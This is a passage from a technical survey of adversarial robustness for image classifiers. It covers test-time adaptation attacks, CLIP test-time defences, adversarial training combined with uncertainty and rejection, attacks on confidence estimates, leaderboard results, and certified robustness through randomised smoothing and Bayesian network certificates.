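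In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced the mean with the median. They prove that a single malicious value can move the mean by any amount, but the median stays within bounds as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. The next table applies both remedies to the example above, assuming that the honest values follow a bell curve and that the training-time mean and standard deviation are also 0 and 1.

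| Statistics used | Centre | Spread | Result for 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Attacked batch | 0.50 | 2.39 | −0.04 |
| Mixed, τ = 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.70 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.07 | 2.43 | 0.14 |

Both remedies preserve the sign, but MedBN still measures the spread by averaging squared distances from the median, so its theorem does not cover the divisor. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which gave a strong defence but lowered accuracy substantially.

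The attacker in these tests knew about MedBN. On CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images out of 200, MedBN cut the success rate of the targeted attack on Tent from 72.36% to 18.36%. On ImageNet-C, with 20 malicious images, the rate fell from 91.47% to 0.44%. When the model adapted its statistics without an attack, MedBN lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 2.9 on ImageNet-C.

Park and colleagues also found that uncertainty was a poor filter for malicious images. Some adaptation methods skip images with high entropy or low confidence, but the malicious images tended to have low entropy. Malicious images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards.

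*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that these attacks assume too much access. An adapting model usually runs on a company's servers and changes with every query, so an outsider would not normally have its current parameters or see other users' images. The paper proposes testing with an attacker who has neither. Wu and colleagues had already suggested that an attacker might use images found online in place of other users' images.

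### Test-time defences for CLIP

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for a model as large as CLIP, and can make it worse at tasks it was not retrained for. Researchers have therefore returned to defences that do not change its weights.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, noticed that a little random noise moves an attacked image's embedding f(x), the vector that CLIP compares with those of the class descriptions, less than a clean image's. Their defence, TTC, measures the relative movement:

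τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If τ is below 0.2, TTC treats the image as attacked and runs two steps of PGD, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, to move the embedding as far as possible from its original position. Otherwise it adds only the noise. TTC takes low sensitivity to small noise as a sign of an attack, but the Hedge Defense paper had reported that attacked images are more sensitive to it, so this sign may depend on the model.

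Moving away from a wrong answer does not guarantee moving towards the right one, so Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, tried to estimate the right direction. ATAC makes five copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated, and computes the difference between the original image's embedding and each copy's. If the five differences point in nearly the same direction, ATAC takes this as a sign of an attack and moves the original embedding by seven times their average.

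Su and Balogh attacked CLIP with ten steps of PGD at 4/255. The table gives accuracy on clean and attacked images, and the time to classify 1,000 images. R-TPT, another defence, combines predictions from many altered views of the image and favours predictions with low entropy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Country211 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 85.12%, 0.43% | 15.25%, 0.00% | 3.6 s |
| TTC | 81.18%, 28.51% | 11.99%, 2.44% | 20.7 s |
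| R-TPT | 82.19%, 33.84% | 13.40%, 0.42% | 916.3 s |
| ATAC | 79.39%, 91.80% | 16.45%, 65.55% | 18.4 s |

ATAC was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, and on Country211 it was four times as accurate. As with Meta Invariance Defense, these figures cannot be robust accuracies. The attack probably reveals the correct label. It uses that label to push the image away from the correct class, so a defence that reverses the push can recover a label that CLIP would not have found by itself. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks, but report that it still did better than earlier defences when they limited or removed the flaw.

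Such scores are possible because the usual test attacks CLIP without its defence. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) tests its own method and the ones it compares, including TTC and R-TPT, in this way. It argues that this is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what protects it. Robustness under this test is a much weaker claim than white-box robustness. An attacker who knew about TTC could try to keep τ above 0.2 so that the counterattack never starts, much as PGD+ keeps uncertainty below a rejection threshold.

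Results from different papers are also hard to compare. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) reports 82.1% accuracy for R-TPT on attacked CIFAR-10 images, whereas Su and Balogh measured 33.84%. It also reports 78.5% for the anti-adversary method, against 1.1% for CLIP alone, although Croce and colleagues had found that the method added no robustness to their model. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which adjusts the strength of the correction to each image, reports substantial gains across attack types and budgets. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports an improvement over TTC under 100 steps of PGD, but using more steps or a larger budget does not make an attack adaptive.

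Su and Balogh tested TTC and ATAC with adaptive attacks, and both lost most of their robustness at a perturbation size of 4/255. They describe ATAC's remaining robustness as "nontrivial" and higher than that of other test-time defences.

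## 2018–2026: Adversarial training combined with uncertainty

Adversarial training had held up better than most alternatives, so some researchers kept it and added uncertainty estimation. Some hoped to raise robust accuracy, while others wanted the network to reject attacked images that it could not classify correctly. A rejection rule also gives the attacker a second target, because distorting the uncertainty estimate can defeat the rule without changing any predicted class.

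### Adversarial training for a Bayesian network

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, trained a variational Bayesian network on adversarial examples. Each weight has its own normal distribution, with a mean μ and a standard deviation exp(s), so the network has twice as many parameters as an ordinary one. If q is the resulting distribution over all the weights and p is the prior, Adv-BNN aims to

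minimise over μ and s: Σ over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of the average, over w ~ q, of L(f_w(x + δ), y) ] + KL(q ‖ p)

The objective adds an inner maximum to ordinary variational inference, so the network has to withstand the perturbation that does the most damage on average across the sampled networks. The KL term keeps the weights close to the prior. Liu and colleagues reduce this term for small datasets or large networks because it can be too strong there.

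Training alternates between two steps. The first runs PGD on the image, drawing new weights each time it computes a gradient. The second keeps the attacked image fixed, draws weights once more and updates μ and s.

Liu and colleagues hoped that adding random weights to adversarial training would keep the gradient of the loss with respect to the input small around test images as well as training images. For a small perturbation of size ε, the worst-case loss is roughly the clean loss plus ε times the size of this gradient. Adversarial training alone keeps the gradient small around the training images, but on datasets such as CIFAR-10 it remains large around test images.

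The table shows accuracy before and after PGD. ImageNet-143 is a subset of ImageNet with 143 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.035 | 80.3% → 31.1% | 79.7% → 45.4% |
| STL-10, 0.035 | 63.2% → 27.4% | 59.9% → 37.6% |
| ImageNet-143, 0.01 | 48.7% → 23.0% | 47.3% → 39.3% |

A Bayesian network without adversarial training gained no robustness, as Feng and colleagues also found later. But the ordinary CIFAR-10 network was a weak baseline. Mądry and colleagues' network had kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at a slightly smaller budget of 8/255, so Adv-BNN did about as well as the best ordinary network of the time.

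### The dispute over one random draw

Liu and colleagues drew only one network for each PGD step. They argued that the noise would cancel over many steps, and reported that accuracy hardly changed when they increased the number of steps from 20 to 1,000.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, objected that the gradient from a single sampled network can point the attack in an unrepresentative direction. If the gradient for one pixel has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across the sampled networks, a single draw has the right sign only 54% of the time. PGD uses only the sign, so it moves the pixel the wrong way in nearly half its steps. The average of 100 draws has the right sign 84% of the time. Extra steps with single draws help less than one might expect, because each is almost as likely to undo progress as to add to it.

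Zimmermann attacked the released STL-10 model with gradients averaged over many draws of its random weights. He also trained a better ordinary network and a version of Adv-BNN that used averaged gradients in training. An ordinary network has no random weights, so averaging does not change its gradients.

| Network | No attack | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
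|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged in training | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN was no more robust than the ordinary network. The retrained version did slightly better, but Zimmermann thought the choice of training settings alone might explain the difference. These results may still overstate Adv-BNN's robustness, because he averaged the gradients of separate losses, which Feng and colleagues later identified as a weaker attack than one on the loss of the averaged prediction.

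Adv-BNN may still have one advantage, since its clean accuracy was six points higher than that of Zimmermann's ordinary network. That network was more robust than Liu's baseline, but its clean accuracy was nine points lower. Zimmermann tested only STL-10 because of problems in the published code for the other two datasets, so he did not check the largest claimed gain, on ImageNet-143. Both sides used only PGD attacks, whereas later tests of the unified Bayesian framework included PGD+.

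### Teaching confidence to fall

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly and confidently within the perturbation budget. It does not constrain predictions beyond that budget, and adversarial examples often lie just outside it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argued that a network can sensibly extend low confidence, but not high confidence, to regions it has never seen. Their method, CCAT, trains the network to lower its confidence as an image moves towards an adversarial example, in the hope that confidence will stay low further out. The system then rejects low-confidence predictions.

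Half of each batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. For each image in the other half, training proceeds as follows:

1. Find the perturbation that gives the highest probability to any wrong class: maximise over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε the value of max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ).
2. Compute how much of the original label to keep: λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)^ρ, with ρ = 10.
3. Set the target to ỹ = λ · (the correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for each of the K classes).
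4. Train on the loss L(f(x + δ), ỹ).

With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.64 at a twentieth of the budget and 0.41 at a tenth. At half the budget or more, it is 0.10, the same as for every other class. Step 1 looks for a confident wrong answer because an unsure one doesn't help the attacker if the system would reject it.

Lower confidence can also help clean accuracy. Suppose two training images of different classes lie exactly one perturbation budget apart. Adversarial training trains the network to predict both labels at both points, so at best it misclassifies only the rarer image. CCAT trains the network to predict equal class probabilities at the edge of each neighbourhood, which does not contradict the other image's label, so the network can classify both correctly.

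Stutz and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that 99% of correctly classified clean images passed. They used up to seven attacks for each type of perturbation, most of which maximised the confidence of a wrong answer, and kept the most confident adversarial example found for each image. Their PGD ran for 1,000 steps from 11 starting points and undid any step that failed to improve the objective. Testing CCAT required these adaptive attacks. On SVHN, the best single run produced an error rate of 23.6% for CCAT, compared with 39.1% for all the attacks together. For ordinary adversarial training, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%.

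The next table gives that error rate for several types of attack. The rate is the share of test images with at least one accepted version within the attacker's limits for which the method misclassifies such a version. Both methods could reject images, and both trained only on changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value.

| Attacker's limit | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
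|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per pixel value (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| 0.06 per pixel value | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean length of 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Sum of all changes up to 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Ten pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

CCAT did much better than adversarial training against most kinds of attack that neither network had trained on. On clean CIFAR-10 images, its error after rejection was 6.7%, compared with 15.5% for adversarial training. But CCAT did worse on CIFAR-10 against the attack used in training, where an adversarially trained network released by Mądry's group had an error of only 45.1%. Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 when the attack's budget was doubled, although CCAT's extrapolation was meant to handle this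 case.

### The cost of rejecting small changes

Stutz's error rate does not count rejecting an attacked image as an error. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, considered this too generous. If a self-driving car's classifier rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign that it could have read, a person may have to take over.

On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy was 75.50% if rejecting an attacked image counted as a success. But an attacker could put the classifier out of action with much smaller changes. For 99.30% of the test images, CCAT rejected some version that differed from the original by no more than 0.02 per pixel. Its training target encourages this, since it gives the correct class a probability of only 0.64 when the perturbation is a twentieth of the budget.

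Chen and colleagues replace the free rejection with a cost ℓ(r) that falls, or at least does not rise, with the size r of the perturbation. The attacker picks whichever altered version is most expensive for the system:

total robust loss = average, over test images, of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer; ℓ(‖δ‖) if it rejects; 0 if it is right ]

For example, the loss for rejecting an image might be 1 for changes of up to 4/255 and 0 for larger ones, with the attacker limited to changes of 8/255. Chen and colleagues prove that rejection can help in such a case. Suppose an image lies more than 6/255 from an ordinary classifier's decision boundary, and the system rejects any input within 2/255 of that boundary. A change of up to 4/255 leaves the image more than 2/255 from the boundary, so the system accepts it and classifies it correctly. To get a wrong answer accepted,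 the attacker has to push the image more than 2/255 past the boundary, which takes a total change of more than 8/255. A classifier that is robust only to changes of 6/255 can therefore be used to build a system that withstands changes of up to 8/255.

Nobody can measure the exact distance to a large network's decision boundary, so a practical system has to approximate this rule. Chen and colleagues' system, CPR, does so by rejecting inputs whose predictions are inconsistent. They report that, under adaptive attacks, CPR lowered total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods. The reduction held both for the type of attack used in training and for other types, where CCAT had shown its main advantage.

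*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) raises a different objection to CCAT, which is that it controls the probability of the true class during training, but only the highest probability is available in use, and that may belong to a wrong class. The paper combines the two quantities. When the highest probability is above one half, the true class's probability is also above one half if the answer is right, and below one half if it is wrong, because the probabilities add up to 1. Among these confident answers, rejecting those whose true class has a probability below one half would therefore remove every error. The true class's probability is unknown in use, so the method trains the network to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong.

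### Attacks that leave the predicted class alone

PGD+ and the attacks on CCAT are designed to cause new errors that the rejection rule misses. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) introduced ACE, an attack that changes only the classifier's confidence and leaves every prediction the same. ACE moves correctly classified images towards the decision boundary without crossing it, and wrongly classified images away from it.

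Suppose a network classifies eight of ten images correctly, and the system rejects the two answers with the lowest confidence. If these are the two errors, all eight accepted answers are right. After ACE, the two errors may have the highest confidence, so the system rejects two correct answers and accepts six right and two wrong ones. Its accuracy on accepted images is then 75%, which is lower than the 80% it would have without rejection. The network's accuracy on all ten images is still 80%, so someone who monitors only that figure would not notice the attack.

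Such an attack can use much smaller perturbations than an ordinary one. With two classes, a confidence of 95% corresponds to a difference of 2.94 between the raw scores, and a confidence of 80% to a difference of 1.39. If the system rejects anything below 80%, an attacker starting from a correct answer at 95% has to reduce the difference by 1.55 to get it rejected, but by 2.94 to change it. If the difference shrinks in proportion to the perturbation, a perturbation about half as large is enough to cause a rejection.

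ACE treats correct and wrong predictions differently, so the attacker has to know which are which. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) drops this requirement and defines two attacks on any uncertainty estimate U:

overconfidence: minimise U(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

underconfidence: maximise U(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The paper focuses on the first attack and extends it to semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to each pixel. An attacker can lower a classifier's uncertainty by running PGD towards the class that the network already predicts.

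When a system rejects uncertain predictions and passes them to a person, an overconfidence attack makes it act on the network's existing errors instead of rejecting them. An underconfidence attack makes it reject correct answers, so people have to do work that the classifier was supposed to save them. In a medical setting, this might delay a diagnosis.

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) changes a network's confidence without changing the predicted class. The attacks target calibration, the match between a network's confidence and how often it is right. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) searches for the perturbation that minimises confidence while keeping the prediction correct, then trains the network on the perturbed inputs.

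### Whether ordinary adversarial training is enough

In *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2026) argue from theory and experiments that ordinary adversarial training also makes uncertainty estimates more secure, so designers may not need a special defence against attacks on those estimates. They tested publicly available robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and a robust segmentation model on Pascal-VOC, a set of photographs of everyday scenes.

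Adversarial training should give some protection against underconfidence attacks on correct predictions, because it directly lowers the worst-case cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, so if no perturbation within the budget can raise the loss on an image above 0.22, none can push that probability below 80%. Lowering the worst-case loss therefore limits both underconfidence and misclassification.

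The argument does not extend to images that the network already gets wrong, or to test images on which the worst-case loss is high. A high loss means that the true class has a low probability, and training on other images does not limit how much of the remaining probability one wrong class can take. On CIFAR-10, even good adversarially trained networks misclassify more than a quarter of the images under AutoAttack.

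According to the 2024 version of Ledda's paper, nearly all earlier studies of these attacks targeted the data uncertainty of a single fixed network, and only Ledda's group had attacked model uncertainty in this setting. The protection that adversarial training gives a single network may therefore not extend to disagreement among several networks.

Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks* that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to underconfidence attacks. This is less favourable than the conclusion of Ledda and colleagues but need not contradict it, because adversarial training can make such attacks harder than they are against an ordinary network and still let them push the confidence of many correct answers below a threshold.

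Martínez-Martínez and colleagues designed two underconfidence attacks. One splits the probability between two classes, and the other, ConfSmooth, spreads it over all of them. Which one works better depends on the rejection rule. With ten classes, an even split between two has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69, while a nearly even split among all ten has a confidence just over 0.1 and an entropy close to 2.30. A system that rejects predictions with confidence below 0.6 would reject both, but one that rejects predictions with entropy above 1 would reject only the second.

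The researchers' underconfidence attack outperformed the best earlier one in 14 of 15 combinations of dataset and network. Their defence, Underconfidence Adversarial Training, trains the network on these attacks instead of on misclassification attacks. They report that on CIFAR-10 it was the most robust method against every underconfidence attack they tried. They also report that it resisted misclassification at least as well as adversarial training did, with half as many gradient steps. An image pushed close to the boundary is nearly an adversarial example, so training on such images could plausibly protect against both kinds of attack.

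### Evidential adversarial training

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compares six existing forms of adversarial training as selective classifiers and proposes a new one, EV-AT. Like the evidential networks of 2018, EV-AT uses a network that outputs the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution. The system rejects an image if the entropy of the average prediction, α/α₀, is too high.

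EV-AT combines a loss on clean images with a penalty for how far an attack can move the network's output:

minimise the average of L_EV(α(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(ln α(x), ln α(x + δ))

where L_EV(α, y) = −ln(α_y/α₀) + λ · KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

The first term of the clean loss is the cross-entropy of the average prediction. The second term penalises only evidence for wrong classes, because α̃ is α with the evidence for the correct class removed. For an image of the first class with α = (10, 3, 1), the first term is −ln(10/14) = 0.34. The second term uses α̃ = (1, 3, 1) and pulls the 3 down towards 1.

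D is a modified KL divergence that treats the logarithms of the parameters, ln α, like ordinary class scores. With logarithms, a parameter's change from 1 to 2 counts as much as a change from 50 to 100. Using them also ties the penalty to the quantities that decide rejection. If an attack cannot change any ln α by more than 0.1, it cannot change any class probability by a factor of more than e^0.2, or 1.22, so a probability of 60% cannot fall below 49%. But training reduces these changes only for the attacks that PGD finds on training images, so it does not guarantee such a limit for a new image.

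Sournac and colleagues trained the same WideResNet-34-10 with each method and attacked it using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. They measured rejection by the AUGRC, where lower is better. This is the share of all images that are both accepted and misclassified, averaged over every acceptance rate, with the least uncertain images accepted first.

If a share e of the answers is wrong, a random ranking gives an AUGRC of e/2. A perfect ranking puts all the correct answers before the errors and gives e²/2, the lowest possible value. The last column of the table shows this limit, calculated from the accuracy under attack. The results are for CIFAR-10 with basic data augmentation. TRADES penalises differences between clean and attacked predictions, AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training, and IKL-AT uses the same divergence as EV-AT on ordinary class scores.

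| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUGRC, AutoAttack | Lowest possible AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 51.63% | 12.32% | 11.70% |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.89% | 55.85% | 11.26% | 9.75% |
| IKL-AT | 85.04% | 56.18% | 11.27% | 9.60% |
| EV-AT | 88.16% | 55.38% | 10.70% | 9.95% |

Sournac and colleagues conclude that methods which improve robust accuracy can worsen the ranking of uncertain answers. In the table, for example, IKL-AT had the highest accuracy under attack but was 1.67 points above its limit, compared with 0.62 points for ordinary adversarial training. EV-AT was 0.75 points above its limit, so it ranked its errors about as well as ordinary adversarial training. EV-AT's lower AUGRC under attack came mostly from making fewer errors.

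EV-AT reached 71.84% accuracy and 6.52% AUGRC, averaged over four kinds of data augmentation and over clean and attacked images. The best earlier method, TRADES with AWP, reached 70.29% and 7.68%. Much of the gain in accuracy was on clean images. EV-AT was also more accurate than IKL-AT (82.96% compared with 81.37%) when the budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

The gain also depends on AWP. With a different augmentation, AugMix, EV-AT had an average accuracy of 71.51% and an AUGRC of 6.67%. Without AWP, accuracy fell to 68.46% and AUGRC rose to 8.21%. Ordinary adversarial training had 67.78% and 7.93% in the same setting, so EV-AT without AWP was slightly more accurate but slightly worse at rejection. Removing the penalty on movement did far more damage, reducing average accuracy to 20.11%. The attack on the evidence seems to matter little, because training with an ordinary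 cross-entropy attack gave nearly the same accuracy, 71.26%, and a better AUGRC, 6.38%.

All the rankings in the table are much closer to perfect than to random ones, which would have an AUGRC of 22% to 24%. The choice of attack probably explains part of this. AutoAttack leaves an image unaltered when it fails, so the correctly classified images may include many clean ones, which are easy to recognise as such. It also stops once it causes an error, without trying to make the network confident in that error. Sournac and colleagues also tested PGD with 20 and 100 steps, but PGD targets the prediction too. Neither attack works like PGD+ or ACE, which had ruined the rankings of other networks.

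Even so, to keep the error rate among accepted images at 5% under AutoAttack, TRADES with AWP had to reject 74% of the attacked images and IKL-AT had to reject 77%.

### Comparison with plain adversarial training

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and records any attack that lowers that accuracy further. The table gives some of its CIFAR-10 entries as of April 2026, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

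| Defence | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-94-16, 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-70-16, 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 68.06% |
| Adversarial training with improved augmentation, WideResNet-34-10 | 88.71% | 57.81% | 57.81% |
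| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |

The leading network has held first place since 2024. Its lead of almost 30 points over Mądry's network comes from its larger size, synthetic training images and better training methods, not from uncertainty. The last column is necessary because an attack adapted to a defence can change the ranking. MeanSparse, which makes the features of a trained network sparser, would rank first under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its additional operation put it in second place.

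EV-AT's accuracy is good for the size of its network but not a record. The 2022 network with improved augmentation, which has the same architecture and used no extra data, beats EV-AT with basic augmentation by half a point on clean images and by more than two points under AutoAttack. Sournac and colleagues gave every method the same training budget, so their comparison of the training objectives is fair, but a user who wants only robust accuracy has better options.

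Adaptive smoothing combines an accurate ResNet-152 with an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16, and a third network controls the mixture. The combination is two points more accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 in the table, but 2.6 points less accurate under attack. MixedNUTS, a similar combination that needs no further training, is 95.19% accurate on clean images and 69.71% accurate under attack. These mixtures reduce the loss of clean accuracy caused by adversarial training, but they do not make the classifier more robust.

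On CIFAR-100, the best entry RobustBench lists has a clean accuracy of 75.22% and a robust accuracy of 42.66%, so a usable way to reject errors would be especially helpful there. But the leaderboard gives no credit for rejection, and its attacks do not target uncertainty. Users therefore can't tell from a high rank whether the network will make its remaining errors with high confidence.

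## 2019–2026: What can be proved about detection, rejection and prediction sets

The robust accuracies on a leaderboard are upper bounds, which a stronger attack can lower. A certificate provides a bound from below. It is a proof that, for a given classifier and a given image x,

prediction at x + δ = prediction at x, for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The proof covers every perturbation within the budget, so no later attack within that budget can change a certified prediction unless the proof or the software contains a mistake. An attacker can still exceed the budget or change the image in a way that the chosen norm does not limit. A certified prediction may also be wrong from the start. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under the best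 known attack.

Exact certification methods always determine whether a harmful perturbation exists. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that none of them worked at the time on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods work on larger networks but may fail to certify an image that is safe. Bitterwolf and colleagues used a conservative method to prove their limits on confidence for unfamiliar images.

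### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided analysing the network's layers. They turned any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the class that f chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image:

g(x) = the most probable value of f(x + n), where each value of n is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Suppose f gives the top class with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Then g returns the same class for every perturbation with a Euclidean length below

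R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The proof is based on the worst case. Among all classifiers f that give the top class a probability of 90% at x, the one that loses the most votes when the image moves has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation. Moving the image by a distance r lowers this classifier's top-class probability to Φ(1.28 − r/0.5), which is 75% at r = 0.3 and 50% at r = 0.64. Every other classifier with the same probability at x keeps at least as many votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula cannot be improved without further information about f, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond R.

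Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and compute a lower bound on the candidate's probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
3. If the lower bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

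The guarantee is therefore statistical, with at most a 0.1% chance that the procedure returns too large a radius. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

The table shows the results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius. Cohen and colleagues trained the underlying ResNet-50 networks on noisy images because networks trained without noise classify such images poorly.

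| Radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time, but the radii are small compared with the usual budgets for changes to each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean radius of 0.64 covers every perturbation that changes each value by up to 0.64/√3072, or about 3/255. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of only about a third of one brightness step if every value changes, although it also covers larger changes to a few pixels.

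### Abstention under attack

Making a prediction takes far fewer copies than certifying one. With 100 copies per image, the smoothed ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds and was 65% accurate. It abstained on 12% of unattacked images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

An attacker can use this rule to stop the system from answering. The right class is guaranteed to stay ahead of the others within the certified radius, but near the edge its lead may be too small for a limited number of copies to confirm. With two classes and 100 copies, the test requires about 67 votes to 33. In the example with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the top class is guaranteed a probability of at least 67% only up to a distance of 0.42. Between that distance and the certified radius of 0.64, an attacker may be able to make the system abstain more than half the time. Cohen and colleagues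 suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class leads by a set margin.

### Noise in the image and uncertainty about the weights

Smoothing and Bayesian neural networks both combine many random predictions, but smoothing randomly changes the image, while a Bayesian network draws new weights. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* points out that standard smoothing involves no inference about the model's parameters. It treats smoothing as a special case of its approach, in which the defender models the attack as Gaussian noise.

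The designer of a smoothed classifier chooses the noise and knows its distribution exactly, which is why there is a simple formula for the effect of changing the image. A distribution over weights provides no such formula. Agreement across noisy copies also does not mean that the training data support the answer. A smoothed classifier could label every noisy copy "truck" when the object is of a kind absent from its training data, and the certificate would then guarantee that wrong answer for every nearby image.

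### Certificates for Bayesian networks

The theorem on vanishing gradients by Bortolussi and colleagues concerns infinitely wide networks with unlimited data. A certificate has to apply to a particular trained network. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculated a lower bound on

P_safe = the probability, over weights w drawn from the posterior, that f_w gives the required class for every image within the budget

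If P_safe is 0.9, an attacker cannot fool 90% of the sampled networks anywhere within the budget. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior and build a box around it, so that each weight can vary within an interval.
2. Pass the box of weights and the box of allowed images through the network together, calculating the range of every unit's output.
3. If the required class must win for every combination of weights and image, count the box as safe.
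4. Repeat with new weights, merge any boxes that overlap, and add up the posterior probabilities of the safe ones.

Step 2 extends the interval calculation that Bitterwolf and colleagues used for fixed weights. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 0.36 and 0.66. A negative weight reverses which end of the pixel's range gives the larger product, so the method checks all four combinations of endpoints. A version that uses linear functions instead of intervals gave slightly tighter bounds in tests on collision-avoidance data but took about five times as long.

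On MNIST, Wicker and colleagues certified P_safe above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. With 512 units per layer, the bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. But the budget for networks with two hidden layers was only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so an attacker who has to submit an 8-bit image could not change any pixel without exceeding it. The budget for networks with one hidden layer was 0.025, about 6/255.

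A high P_safe also does not guarantee that the averaged prediction is correct. Suppose nine of ten sampled networks give the correct class a probability of 0.51 in a two-class problem, and the tenth gives it 0. Nine networks are right, but the average probability of the correct class is 0.459, so the Bayesian network predicts the wrong class.

A later method, from *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023), bounds the average directly. It calculates the lowest probability that the correct class can receive in each box of weights, multiplies each by the box's posterior probability and adds the results. If two boxes have posterior probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and lowest values of 0.9 and 0.6, the average is at least 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.63, even if the remaining weights contribute nothing. A lower bound above 0.5 certifies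 the classification.

They trained an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 128 units, using a method meant to make it robust. Averaged over 1,000 test images, the lower bound stayed above 0.5 up to a budget of 0.075. They also certified uncertainty by proving that no change to a Fashion-MNIST image within a budget of 0.06 would raise the network's confidence above 0.4, though they could guarantee nothing at 0.10.

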